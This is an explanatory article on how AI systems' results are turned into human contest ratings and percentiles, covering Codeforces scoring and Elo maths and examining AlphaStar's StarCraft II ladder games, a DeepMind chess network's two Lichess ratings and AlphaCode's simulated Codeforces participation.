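# Pitfalls in comparing AI systems with human contest ratings

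## How contests turn results into ratings and percentiles

A contest rating is a number that ranks a person among the others who take part in the same game or competition. Chess has had ratings for decades, and websites for competitive programming and data science now keep them for hundreds of thousands of users. Because these ratings already describe people, AI developers also use them to measure their systems. A company runs its system on a contest, works out where the system would have finished, and announces a rating, a medal or a place in the "top 10%". Such a result compares the system with the entrants of particular contests, not with people in general or with professionals, and it depends on assumptions about how the system took part. Changing either the entrants or the assumptions can change the result substantially.

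Codeforces, a website that holds about two programming contests a week, is a good example because its rules are public and AI developers often cite its ratings.

### A Codeforces round

A Codeforces contest, called a round, is a set of programming problems that all contestants first see at the same time. They write a program for each problem and submit it to an automatic judge, which runs it on hidden test inputs. The program must give a right answer on every test, within time and memory limits, and one that passes only most of the tests earns no points. Early rules by the site's creator, Mike Mirzayanov, set a default of two hours and five problems, but rounds today often have more problems and can last three hours.

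Speed counts. In the standard format each problem has a starting value, and that value falls every minute. The user djm03178 set out the formula in a 2024 guide to the site. A contestant who solves a problem of value *x* in minute *t* of a round lasting *d* minutes, after *w* failed submissions, receives

$$\max\left(0.3x,\; x - \left\lfloor \frac{120\,x\,t}{250\,d} \right\rfloor - 50w\right)$$

In a two-hour round, a 1,000-point problem loses 4 points a minute, and a failed submission deducts as many points as 12.5 minutes of delay. Suppose someone solves four problems worth 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 points in minutes 5, 20, 50 and 100, with no failed submissions. They would score 3,810, while a program that submitted the same four solutions during the first minute would score 5,000. The 1,190-point gap is larger than the full value of the 1,000-point problem, even though both solved the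 same problems.

During a standard round, the judge runs each submission on only some of the tests, called "pretests". It runs the full set after the round, and a program that fails then scores nothing and can't be fixed. Contestants can also "hack" one another's programs by finding an input that makes them fail. A successful hack earns 100 points, and a failed attempt loses 50.

Codeforces sorts its rounds into divisions by difficulty, and each division's rounds count only for contestants within certain rating limits. *CODEELO* (Quan, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a project to rate language models on the site's problems, collected the rounds held between May and November 2024. The table combines its figures with the ranking rules in djm03178's guide. Problem difficulty is on the same scale as contestants' ratings.

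| Division | Contestants it counts for | Average number of problems | Average problem difficulty | What decides the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Div. 1 | 1900 and above | 7.0 | 2533 | Points, falling with time |
| Div. 1 + 2 | Everyone | 9.1 | 2106 | Points, falling with time |
| Div. 2 | 2100 and below | 6.5 | 1779 | Points, falling with time |
| Div. 3 | 1600 and below | 7.5 | 1436 | Problems solved, then penalty |
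| Div. 4 | 1400 and below | 8.3 | 1276 | Problems solved, then penalty |

In Div. 3, Div. 4 and the site's "Educational" rounds, every problem has equal weight. Time only breaks ties between contestants who solved the same number of problems. Each solved problem adds a penalty equal to the minute it was solved, plus ten for each earlier failed submission on it. A fast system gains less from its speed in these rounds than in a standard round, because speed can't make up for solving fewer problems.

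### From a place to a rating

Codeforces uses an Elo-type rating, a generalisation of the system that Arpad Elo devised for chess. The difference between two ratings predicts how often one contestant will finish ahead of the other. If contestant *i* has rating $r_i$ and contestant *j* has rating $r_j$, the chance that *i* beats *j* is

$$P_{i,j} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}$$

Under the Elo formula, a person's expected score against an equally rated opponent is 0.5. It rises to about 0.75 with a 200-point lead and about 0.9 with a 400-point lead, regardless of how high or low the two ratings are.

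A programming round has thousands of entrants and produces one ranking, so the site needs a way from pairs to places. Take a contestant with rating *r* and add up, over everyone else in the field, the chance that each of them finishes ahead. The sum is the contestant's expected rank. To rate a result, run this backwards: put in the rank *m* that the contestant actually achieved and find the *r* that makes the equation true. In the form that Quan and colleagues use for language models, with *n* human entrants,

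$$m = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r - r_i)/400}}$$

The right-hand side falls steadily as *r* rises, so there is only one solution, which a computer finds by repeatedly halving the interval.

An artificial field makes the arithmetic easy. Let 1,000 people take part, all with a rating of 1400. Every term in the sum is then the same, and finishing 100th requires

$$100 = \frac{1000}{1 + 10^{(r-1400)/400}}$$

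so $10^{(r-1400)/400} = 9$ and *r* is about 1782. For 50th place the 9 becomes 19, and *r* is about 1911. Now suppose that two contestants solved the same problems with the same number of failures, and one finished 50th and the other 100th because the first was quicker. Speed alone has added 130 points. (Codeforces itself adds one to the sum, because places start at one, which would make the two figures about 1784 and 1915.)

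In the same field, one place is worth less than a point around the middle, but moving from second to first raises the result from about 2479 to about 2600. No contestant can score higher than that in this round, because the equation uses only rank, so an easy win gets the same figure as a narrow one. A very strong entrant in a weak field is therefore hard to measure, and the estimate depends on a few people near the top.

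A given place corresponds to a higher rating when the field is stronger. If all 1,000 people had a rating of 1900, 100th place would correspond to 2282. In principle, this corrects for harder opposition, so a contestant should get about the same rating in any division. That is only roughly true for people, and it can fail badly for language models. *When Elo Lies* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found gaps of up to 1,122 points between divisions for the same model.

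### One good day and a long record

The 1782 in the example is a performance rating, which is the rating of a player who would be expected to get the rank the contestant got in that one contest. The rating on the contestant's profile builds up over many contests. In *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions*, Ebtekar and Liu (2021) model this difference by assuming that each player has a skill that changes slowly, and performs in each contest at that skill plus a random deviation. They note that shorter contests tend to be more variable.

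Codeforces deliberately reduces how much a single contest changes a rating. *Open Codeforces Rating System* (MikeMirzayanov, 2015) describes the method. The site takes the geometric mean of a contestant's expected and actual places, finds the rating at which that mean would be the expected place, and moves the contestant's rating halfway toward it. *Thoughts on Codeforces Rating System* (rng_58, 2017) estimates that about a quarter of a new rating comes from the latest contest and three quarters from all the earlier ones.

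Suppose a person rated 1400 enters the artificial field and finishes 100th. Their expected place was 501st, and the geometric mean of 501 and 100 is about 224, which corresponds to a rating of about 1617. The site moves the profile rating halfway from 1400 to 1617, to about 1508, before its corrections against inflation. The same result gives a performance rating of nearly 1800. If greater speed had lifted the person to 50th, the profile rating would have been about 1546, a gain of fewer than 40 points, compared with 130 for the performance rating.

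A human has to keep performing at the 1800 level to display a rating of 1800. A developer who computes an AI system's performance rating from one contest, or averages a few, skips that requirement. An average over many contests is a fair and less noisy substitute if nobody picks the contests for their results, but a single contest that happened to go well is a poor one.

Rating scales can also change over time, so a reported rating needs a date as well as a platform. AtCoder, a Japanese platform with a similar system, found that newcomers had become stronger over the years and raised newcomers' hidden starting rating from 800 to 1200. AtCoder's *Updating the Internal Rating for First-Time Participants* reports that, in a simulation, some regular users could gain around 200 points within two years from this change alone.

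### The rating of a problem

Codeforces also rates problems, and these ratings are easy to confuse with those of contestants. When Codeforces introduced problem ratings, it defined them as the rating at which a contestant has an even chance of solving the problem during a typical round. The chance at other ratings follows the Elo curve, so a contestant rated 200 points above the problem solves it about three times in four, and one rated 400 points above solves it about nine times in ten.

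Solving a problem rated 2400 therefore does not make anyone a 2400-rated contestant. A person rated 1900 has about a 5% chance of solving such a problem, so they would expect to solve one over twenty rounds that each include one. An AI system that has solved "a 2400-rated problem" may solve such problems about as rarely, or may have made many more attempts than a person could. The claim is informative only if it includes the share of problems solved at each rating level.

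Problem ratings also depend on which problems contestants choose to attempt. For some years the hardest problems in Div. 3 rounds had ratings that were too high. MikeMirzayanov traced this to strong contestants who entered those rounds unofficially and skipped the hard problems, because the formula treated skipped problems as failed ones. He changed the formula in 2020 and said he did not think the new ratings were perfect either.

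### Percentiles and the people behind them

A percentile is the percentage of people in a particular group, called the reference population, who score lower. A score in the "top 10%" is at or above the 90th percentile. A percentile has no meaning without a reference population.

The contestant who finished 100th out of 1,000 was in the top 10% of that round's entrants. The contestant's performance rating of 1782 can also be compared with the ratings of all rated users. In a list from November 2024 published by Quan and colleagues, the 95th percentile is 1751 and the 96th is 1812, which puts the same result in the top 5%. Both percentages are correct, but a press release may give only one. AlphaCode, a program-writing system that DeepMind presented in 2022, had two such percentiles, one among contest entrants and a more favorable one among recently active users.

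Rated users are self-selected. Most adults cannot program, and most professional programmers never enter a contest. Commitment among rated users varies enormously, from people who train daily for years to people who try one round, solve at most one problem, and do not return.

This is visible in the ratings. Under a rule MikeMirzayanov introduced for new accounts, the site calculates a newcomer's results from a hidden rating of 1400 but displays zero. It then closes the gap over the first six contests by adding 500, 350, 250, 150, 100 and 50 points to the displayed rating. Someone who does badly in their first contest and never returns therefore keeps a displayed rating below 500. In the 2024 list, the 15th percentile is 478 and the next is 559. The most likely explanation is that about one in seven rated users entered one contest, did poorly and never returned.

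A newcomer who enters six contests and ends up exactly at the hidden starting level will have a displayed rating of 1400. On the 2024 list, that is higher than the ratings of about 77% of users, and the median is 1073. A good part of this apparent lead over three quarters of competitive programmers therefore comes just from entering six contests.

A system's percentile depends on the group it is compared with. Counting every account that ever received a rating raises the percentile, because that group includes people who gave up, while counting only the entrants of a Div. 1 round lowers it. A comparison with the general public would put almost any working program near the top, since most people would score zero.

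Some researchers prefer a broader reference group for all such comparisons. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education and do the same tasks under the same conditions. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, use the whole world population as the reference. They have no sample of that population, so they ask a language model to extrapolate from the groups that took the tests, which makes their world norm partly an estimate. A representative sample suits reading or everyday reasoning. In contest programming, it would provide little information about the range in which strong systems differ, so self-selected contestants are a more useful reference group, as long as the comparison takes into account who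 they are.

### Entering a contest that is over

Codeforces lets people enter past contests through virtual participation. The contestant works against the clock and sees where the result would have placed, but their rating doesn't change. Codeforces tells people who have already seen the problems not to use it, and forbids participants to read the tutorials or anyone else's code. Even an honest virtual result differs a little from a live one. Contestants can't hack each other's solutions, and the judge applies all the tests at once, so a virtual contestant can fix a mistake that a live contestant who passed the pretests might have discovered too late.

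In simulated participation, researchers test an AI system on a finished contest round. They have the system write programs, get verdicts on them, compute a score under the contest's rules and find where that score would place in the final standings. They then put that place into the expected-rank equation to get a rating. Most AI ratings on Codeforces are produced this way. Somebody has to supply details that the simulation lacks, such as the minute at which the system "submitted" each program and, if it produced one wrong program and one right one, which went first.

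A developer may not know whether a contest problem, or a discussion of its solution, was in the system's training data, whereas a person knows whether they have read the tutorial. The best protection is a prospective test, in which the developer finalizes the system and the rules before the problems are known. Most contest figures come from retrospective tests, which are run after the problems are known.

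### How many answers did it take?

A language model can write a thousand programs for a problem in the time a person needs to write one. Each complete program is a candidate, and a candidate sent to the judge is a submission. Contest rules penalise only submissions. Selection is any procedure for deciding which candidates to submit, such as running them all on the example inputs in the problem statement and discarding those that fail.

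Researchers describe the effect of repeated attempts with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* candidates is correct. Suppose that each candidate for some problem has a 2% chance of being right, independently of the others. Then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - 0.98^k$$

which is 2% for one candidate, about 18% for ten and about 87% for a hundred. Let the system generate a hundred candidates and submit ten. If it picks the ten at random, it solves the problem 18% of the time. If the example inputs happen to weed out ninety wrong programs and no right ones, it solves the problem 87% of the time, with the same model and the same ten submissions. A human contestant who solved such problems 87% of the time would be a different sort of programmer from one who managed 2%. For the machine the whole difference lies in the computing budget and the filter.

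Real candidates are not independent, so the gains are usually smaller than this formula suggests. OpenAI's 2024 model o1-mini solved about 27% of the problems that Quan and colleagues gave it with one attempt and about 40% with eight. If every attempt at every problem had an independent 27% chance of success, eight attempts would have solved 92%. Instead, the model mostly failed again on the problems it had failed before. Pass@*k* also leaves out the contest's penalty for failed submissions. If the correct program is the tenth submission on a 1,000-point problem, the nine failures before it can lower the score by 450 points, but pass@10 still counts the problem as solved.

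## AlphaStar and a chess network on live game ladders

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has twice let a system play real people on a live ladder, which avoids the guesswork of simulating participation. AlphaStar played the video game StarCraft II in 2019, and a chess network later played on the website Lichess. Their ratings still depended on how each system was allowed to play and on its opponents.

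### The matches that started the dispute

StarCraft II is a war game, usually for two players, who each command one of three "races" (Protoss, Terran or Zerg). Both players act at the same time, gathering resources, building bases and armies, and fighting for about ten minutes. Speed matters because a player with a smaller army can win a battle by controlling each unit separately. Players measure speed in actions per minute (APM), and professionals exceed 300.

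In December 2018, an early AlphaStar won all ten games against two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. It played one race on one map, and TLO was not playing his usual race. AlphaStar also received information from the whole visible map at once, while a human has to move a camera. DeepMind's January announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), put the system's average at about 280 actions per minute, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. The team concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, not faster clicking.

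The average actions per minute (APM) were misleading. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, used replays to examine what each player was doing at top speed. In one game, MaNa's fastest five seconds came early, while he was switching between groups of units without giving them orders, whereas AlphaStar's came during a battle. In 15 games between professionals, Korzekwa found nobody who clearly exceeded about 450 APM in combat. AlphaStar averaged more than 500 for over five seconds on six occasions, with perfect accuracy and no wasted clicks. He thought this advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the match against MaNa.

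Five days after the announcement, DeepMind clarified that rapid-fire keys had inflated TLO's actions-per-minute figure and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. This removes most of the support for the claim that AlphaStar won through better decisions rather than speed.

### How AlphaStar played on Battle.net

DeepMind's second test took place on Battle.net, the online service where Blizzard Entertainment, the game's publisher, runs its official ladder. In July 2019 European players could opt in to playing AlphaStar, and most did. The normal matchmaking system chose the pairings. Blizzard explained to players in *DeepMind Research on Ladder* that a win or loss against AlphaStar changed their rating like any other game.

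AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts so that opponents would use their usual mix of strategies. Anonymity probably raised its rating, since people who know they are facing a program can look for tricks that confuse it. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that the test does not directly measure how well AlphaStar would resist opponents who played it repeatedly.

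The team also tightened the limits on how AlphaStar played:

- **Actions.** AlphaStar could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, where the January version had been allowed 50. An action could combine selecting units, choosing an ability and picking a target, which the game's own counter records as up to three actions. The cap therefore works out at 264 actions a minute by DeepMind's count and as many as 792 by the game's.
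- **Camera.** AlphaStar had to move a camera, and each move used up one of the 22 actions. Some information about enemy units was available only inside the view. It could still select its own units anywhere on the map, and it received a list of units and their properties instead of a picture.
- **Delay.** About 110 milliseconds passed between a frame of the game and AlphaStar's response to it. The network also chose when to look next, on average 370 milliseconds later.

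DeepMind trained a separate network for each race and tested all three at three points in training. The first test, of 30 games per race, came after the networks had learned only from human replays. The second, of 60 games, came after 27 days of games against other versions of AlphaStar, and the last, of 30 games, after 44 days.

AlphaStar lost its anonymity during the second test. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that players noticed three accounts that had played the same number of games over a similar period. Korzekwa notes that in replays, the suspected accounts never used control groups, the keyboard shortcuts that every strong player uses to select units. DeepMind halted the second test while the ratings were still rising and spread the final test over several accounts.

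Because of this switching, Battle.net did not produce the final ratings. DeepMind calculated them from the results, using Blizzard's model of the chance that a player rated *r* beats one rated $r_i$:

$$P \approx \Phi\left(\frac{r - r_i}{568}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which plays the same role as the curve in the Elo formula. The final rating is the *r* that makes the 30 results most likely. As a check, the team applied the method to TLO's latest 200 matches and got 6,334, while Battle.net's average for him was 6,336. The method seems sound, but its result is closer to a performance rating over 30 games than to the rating a regular player builds up over a season.

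### Above 99.8% of whom?

The final Protoss network won 25 of its 30 games and got a rating of 6,275. The Terran and Zerg networks each won 18, for ratings of 6,048 and 5,835. These ratings are noisy because each is based on only 30 games. Under Blizzard's formula, 18 wins in 30 games against similar opponents gives a standard error of about 130 points. The percentile is much steadier than the rating because so few people play at this level. A rating of 5,531, some 300 points below the Zerg result, is already higher than those of 99.5% of players.

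Vinyals and colleagues computed AlphaStar's percentile over about 90,000 people who had played enough in recent months to hold a league place on the European server. This is a more demanding comparison group than all rated Codeforces users, many of whom tried one contest and left. But a player who beats 99.8% of 90,000 people could still be worse than about 180 players in Europe alone. "Grandmaster" in StarCraft II is the league for the top 200 players in each region, so reaching it is nearly equivalent to reaching that percentile.

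Neither is the same as beating the best players. Dave Churchill, a StarCraft AI researcher who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, told Scientific American that AlphaStar was "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level". He thought it was still vulnerable to strategies it had not encountered before.

### Were the limits strict enough?

DeepMind answered complaints about fairness by saying that no universally accepted standard exists for real-time matches between people and computers, so it had set the conditions with professional players and Blizzard. In DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the October announcement, TLO said that the system's control "doesn't feel superhuman". He consulted on the project and co-authored the paper, so his approval is informed but not independent.

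The paper also compares effective actions per minute, a count meant to leave out redundant commands. AlphaStar averaged between 183 and 211 depending on the race, slightly more than its human opponents' 165 to 205. Its peaks were much lower than theirs, but the highest human reading was 4,166 a minute, which is impossible to reach by pressing keys one at a time. Players can get such numbers by holding a key down, for example to order many identical units. Comparing peaks therefore makes AlphaStar look slower relative to humans than it was.

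A better test is to vary the cap on AlphaStar's action rate. Vinyals and colleagues trained versions of the system under different caps and rated them against a fixed set of other agents. Halving the cap lowered the rating only from 1,540 to 1,536, while cutting it to a quarter lowered the rating to 1,419. Doubling the cap also made the system weaker, at 1,411, possibly because it then spent its training on perfecting small battles instead of learning varied strategies. If AlphaStar had depended mainly on speed, halving the cap should have lowered its rating by far more than 4 points. This is stronger evidence than the testimonials, but it does not settle the matter, because the experiment used one map, one race and no human opponents.

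Korzekwa, who had criticized AlphaStar's speed in the January matches, looked at ladder games thought to be AlphaStar's before the paper came out. He found peaks of no more than 380 actions per minute, which occurred outside combat. His complaint about speed is therefore a strong objection to the January matches but mostly doesn't apply to the ladder result.

An advantage in precision is harder to rule out. TLO conceded to Rock Paper Shotgun, in *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, that the system might recognize that 32 units outnumber 31, where a person would have to judge by eye. He considered such cases marginal, and had also watched AlphaStar blow up its own units. The camera restriction, however, was a handicap. An early version that had learned only from human games beat the game's "elite" built-in opponent 96% of the time without the restriction and 87% with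 it.

### One chess network, two ratings

In the chess case, the same network earned two ratings almost 600 points apart, even though speed was not in dispute. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), first circulated as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, examines how well a network can play without looking ahead. The researchers took positions from 10 million human games and used Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. They trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict those estimates. To play, the network scores each legal move and picks the one with the highest score, without examining the replies.

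The team then ran the chess network as a bot on Lichess, in blitz games, which give each player a few minutes for all their moves. In the standard setup the bot accepted challenges from both people and programs, but people rarely challenge bots, so more than 95% of the games were against other programs. For a second rating, the bot played only people. The table gives both ratings, along with Stockfish's.

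| Player | Opponents on Lichess | Blitz rating | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, 270 million parameters | People only | 2895 | 174 |
| Network, 270 million parameters | Almost only bots | 2299 | 228 |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms on each legal move | Almost only bots | 2713 | 30 |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 s on each position | Almost only bots | 2940 | 42 |

Both ratings belong to the same network, yet under the Elo formula a player rated 2895 should score about 97% against one rated 2299. The paper also gives 2299 as the network's rating in an internal tournament, but the authors used the Lichess result to fix that tournament's scale, so the figure is not a second measurement.

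Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible explanations. One is that people resign lost games while bots play on, which matters because the network is bad at finishing. It rates every forced win at 100%, so it may keep switching between winning plans until the game ends in a draw. It also has no memory of earlier positions, which makes it prone to draws by repetition. The team partly fixed the switching by letting Stockfish choose among the top moves once the game was practically won, so the rated player sometimes used search.

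They also suggest that people and bots on Lichess form two separate pools whose ratings are not directly comparable. Finally, they suggest that the network makes occasional tactical mistakes that bots exploit and people often miss. Strong human players who reviewed the games found evidence for this. The network tended to make risky sacrifices, and most of its losses to bots came from a single blunder. In one game against a person, it made an unsound piece sacrifice, and the opponent made a mistake six moves later.

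The paper does not estimate how much each explanation contributes, but the Stockfish results do show that the two ratings are not on the same scale. The version of Stockfish that spent 50 milliseconds on each move was the network's teacher, and it finished 412 points ahead of the network in the internal tournament. Yet its rating against bots is 182 points below the network's rating against people. Testing Stockfish against only people would have helped to distinguish a mismatch between the pools from a weakness peculiar to the network, but the team tested only its largest network that way.

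### A rating belongs to a pool and a clock

Elo predictions depend only on rating differences, so two groups that never play each other have no common scale. Adding 500 points to everyone in one group would not change the predictions for games within either group, so the results can't show whether the two scales agree. A few games between the groups give only a rough estimate of the offset between their scales.

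Even in a well-connected pool, one number may not describe a player's strength, because A may beat B and B beat C while C beats A. AlphaStar's Zerg network had a rating of 6,500 against Zerg opponents and 5,531 against Terran ones, but these ratings come from six and ten games respectively, so much of the gap may be luck. *CHSM8* (2026), a study of chess networks, has a firmer example. A rival program, ChessLFM, rated about 100 points above two of the study's own networks when all three were measured against Stockfish. Given that gap, the two networks should have scored about 35% against ChessLFM, but they scored 58% and 60%. DeepMind's chess networks rate between 2230 and 2580 when measured against Stockfish.

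Researchers sometimes mix human and bot rating pools without correcting for it. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports a blitz rating of 1493 for its network, "better" than 51% of Lichess players. The network had played 55 blitz games, only 13% of them against people, so its ranking among humans rests on about seven games.

Lichess keeps a separate rating for each speed of play, as *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) describes, and a player's blitz and classical ratings can differ. The difference should be systematic for a program without search, such as DeepMind's network, which needs about 57 milliseconds per position and gains nothing from more time. A person with minutes to think will catch blunders that go unpunished in blitz, so the network's blitz rating of 2895 probably overstates how it would do against the same people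 in slow games. The grandmaster title in chess depends on slow games and on the international federation's own ratings, so a Lichess blitz rating can't show that the network plays at grandmaster level.

Engine lists are another separate pool. On the Computer Chess Rating Lists, where programs play programs at a slower pace, Stockfish was rated 3652 in April 2026, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). Subtracting a human champion's rating from Stockfish's does not give a meaningful margin, though engines have still been stronger than the best people for decades. General-purpose language models were far behind engines that spring. According to the same study, the best of them at chess was OpenAI's o3, which had won a 2025 exhibition between such models. Much stronger language models have appeared since.

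AlphaStar's 2019 result in StarCraft II is a poor guide to what AI could do in 2026. DeepMind declared the challenge complete without having beaten the world's best player, and AlphaStar's rating describes a system that finished training seven years ago.

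## AlphaCode on Codeforces, 2022

DeepMind announced AlphaCode, a program-writing system, in February 2022. DeepMind tested it on contests that had already ended, whereas AlphaStar and the chess network faced live opponents. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) reports an average finish in the "top 54.3%" across ten Codeforces contests, meaning that 54.3% of entrants did better. DeepMind's announcement, *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* (2022), described this as roughly the level of the median competitor.

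### From a problem statement to ten programs

The core of AlphaCode is a language model with 41 billion parameters in its largest version. DeepMind trained it on 715 gigabytes of public code and then on about 13,000 past contest problems, together with correct and incorrect human solutions. The system turns a problem statement into an entry in four steps:

1. The model writes a huge number of candidates, up to a million for one problem, half in Python and half in C++. To make them differ, the system adds a random difficulty rating and random topic labels to the statement each time.
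2. The system runs every candidate on the example inputs in the problem statement and discards those that give a wrong output. This removes about 99% of them. For roughly one problem in ten nothing is left, while for many others thousands of programs survive.
3. A second model invents more test inputs. Nobody knows the right outputs for these, but two programs that agree on all of them probably do the same thing. The system sorts up to 8,192 survivors into clusters according to their outputs on 50 invented inputs.
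4. The system submits one program from the largest cluster, then one from the next largest, and so on, up to ten submissions. Starting with the largest worked best, perhaps because correct programs all behave alike while wrong ones can go wrong in many ways.

The selection steps matter as much as the model. When Li and colleagues picked ten candidates at random without filtering, generating more candidates did not help. In a test with a smaller model and a million candidates per problem, clustering raised the share of problems solved from 24.2% to 28.4%.

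When a problem is too hard for the model, a program can pass the filter only by accident. Codeforces users who read AlphaCode's submissions noted this in the discussion under a post by Una_Shem. One program hard-coded the answers for small cases and did something arbitrary for all the others.

### Ten contests, three runs

DeepMind evaluated AlphaCode on all ten Codeforces contests held between 1 and 28 December 2021 that had more than 5,000 participants. A fixed rule like this leaves little room for picking contests that suit the system. Contest selection is also a question for AlphaCode 2, the system's 2023 successor.

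The 5,000-entrant threshold excludes rounds held only for Div. 1. In 2024, the Codeforces user 123gjweq2 counted only about 5,400 active users rated 1900 or higher, so a round for them alone could hardly draw 5,000 entrants. Excluding these rounds made the opposition weaker, but a contestant at AlphaCode's level could not have entered them officially.

All the training data was public by 14 July 2021, more than four months before the first contest. The team also checked whether old solutions would work on newer problems by trying one known solution to each training problem on a set of later problems. These solutions solved none of the later problems, but they solved 4.1% of the test problems when the team split training and test problems at random instead of by date.

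DeepMind simulated AlphaCode's participation, assuming it had 7,500 of Google's AI chips for the whole contest, or 15,000 chip-hours for a two-hour round. For each problem, the system made its first submission as soon as a small number of candidates had passed the examples, and after 12 minutes at the latest. Five more submissions followed within an hour, and the last four within 108 minutes. Clustering added two minutes each time. DeepMind then sent the chosen programs to the real Codeforces judge, computed AlphaCode's score and looked up where it would have placed.

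AlphaCode solved between one and two problems per contest on average. A count from the published results gives 15 solved in the first run through the ten contests, 18 in the second and 17 in the third. This placed it near the middle because a large share of contestants do no better.

The three runs gave average ranks of 60.3%, 50.8% and 51.9%, and the headline figure is their mean. The team decided on the second and third runs after seeing the first result, and repeating the test improved the headline figure by six points. Averaging three runs is still better than relying on one, and Li and colleagues published all three results. But the later runs reused the first run's candidate programs in a different order, so the results probably vary less than they would have if each run had generated new programs.

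Even reordering the submissions could change a result substantially. In contest 1615, AlphaCode solved only the easiest problem in the first run, after four failed submissions, and 91.2% of entrants finished ahead of it. In the second run it solved the same problem on the first try, and 47.2% finished ahead.

### How much the clock mattered

The times at which AlphaCode would have submitted its programs in a live contest depend on the assumed hardware, so Li and colleagues also computed ranks for the same programs with the smallest and largest possible time penalties. The table shows the percentage of entrants who did better than AlphaCode, averaged over the three runs, for three of the ten contests, along with the average for all ten.

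| Contest | Smallest time penalty | Simulated times | Largest time penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1608 | 43.6% | 46.3% | 95.7% |
| 1618 | 32.2% | 52.2% | 53.5% |
| 1623 | 20.6% | 20.9% | 55.3% |
| All ten | 48.4% | 54.3% | 77.2% |

In contest 1608, AlphaCode solved one problem, in the second minute and without a failed submission. If it had submitted the same program at the very end, it would have dropped from just above the middle to almost last. Roughly half the field must have solved only that problem, so their order depended on speed and failed attempts. In contest 1618, AlphaCode solved harder problems but mostly in the second half, so its simulated result was already close to the worst case.

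The two bounds correspond to different amounts of hardware. With more chips, enough candidates pass the examples sooner, so the system can submit earlier. With unlimited chips, the time penalty would almost disappear and AlphaCode would rank slightly above the median. A developer could therefore get a better rank by adding chips, without improving the model.

The 77.2% figure is based on the assumption that AlphaCode still finds all the same solutions but submits them late. A system with far fewer chips would also generate fewer candidates before the contest ended and would probably solve fewer problems, so the figure does not predict how AlphaCode would perform on a small computer.

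### Without the ten-submission limit

DeepMind, not Codeforces, set the limit of ten submissions per problem. Codeforces penalises failed submissions but allows many more than ten. In the second and third runs, DeepMind also let AlphaCode submit more than ten times per problem. Its average rank improved to 48.8%, and it made an average of 28.8 submissions for each problem it solved, compared with 2.4 under the limit.

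Comparing 48.8% with the headline 54.3% exaggerates the effect of the extra submissions, because the headline figure includes the weak first run. The second and third runs averaged about 51.4% under the limit, so the extra submissions improved the result by only two or three points.

Some of those extra solutions took many submissions. AlphaCode solved one problem rated 900, which is easy by Codeforces standards, on its 360th submission. Under the site's standard scoring, a solved problem keeps at least 30% of its starting value, so a correct solution still earns points after hundreds of failed submissions.

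The ten-submission limit also affects the claim about difficulty. Li and colleagues mention that AlphaCode solved a problem rated 1800, but it did so in only one run, on the 92nd submission. The hardest problem it solved within ten submissions was rated 1700. The limit made AlphaCode's average rank slightly worse but made the comparison with people more reasonable, since few contestants would submit 92 different programs for one problem.

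### Help that a live contestant would not have had

AlphaCode gained one advantage from entering after the contests were over. Some problems accept several correct answers, but the problem statement shows only one. A filter that requires an exact match would discard correct programs that gave a different answer. To avoid this, the team replaced the example output with the one that most human solutions gave, which nobody could have known during the contest.

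Li and colleagues call this a slight advantage and say it affected about five of the problems that AlphaCode solved. Five is more than a fifth of the 23 different problems it solved across all three runs, including those without the submission limit. AlphaCode typically solved one or two problems per contest, so missing one could worsen its result in that contest by dozens of percentage points. The advantage may therefore have been more than slight, though the published results don't show how many of the five AlphaCode would have missed without it.

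Other simplifications mattered less. The simulation left out most of the hacking phase, so AlphaCode got earlier feedback on unusual inputs. The team skipped submissions that were obviously wrong and counted them as failures, which could only lower the result. The combination of two models it entered had done best on earlier problems but turned out slightly worse than the larger model alone.

In August 2022, *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI* pointed out that only DeepMind had provided evaluation data on AlphaCode. This is a fair reservation, but DeepMind made its test unusually easy to check. It named the three Codeforces accounts that held the submitted programs, listed the failures and submission times for every solved problem, and published the less flattering bounds alongside its headline figures. Those disclosures made most of the criticisms above possible.

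### Top 54% and top 28%

Li and colleagues also estimated AlphaCode's Codeforces rating at 1238. They calculated how the rating would have changed if AlphaCode had opened an account and entered the ten contests in order, then averaged the three runs. The result is closer to the rating on a person's profile than to a performance rating from one contest. If about a quarter of each new rating comes from the latest contest, as rng_58 estimated, the starting value makes up only about 6% of the rating after ten contests.

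AlphaCode's rating of 1238 placed it in the top 28% of users who had entered at least one contest in the previous six months, even though it ranked below the median entrant in the contests used to evaluate it.

Li and colleagues suggest that this happens because stronger contestants compete more often. An average over contests counts a person once per contest entered, while a list of active users counts each person only once. Suppose 28 of 100 active users are better than AlphaCode and 72 are worse. If the better ones enter six contests each and the others enter two, the better ones make up 168 of the 312 entries, or 54%. A threefold difference in how often people compete would therefore be enough to explain both figures.

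A Codeforces rule that MikeMirzayanov introduced probably adds to the gap by lowering newcomers' displayed ratings. Someone who performs better than AlphaCode but has entered only one or two contests can appear far below 1238 in a list of active users.

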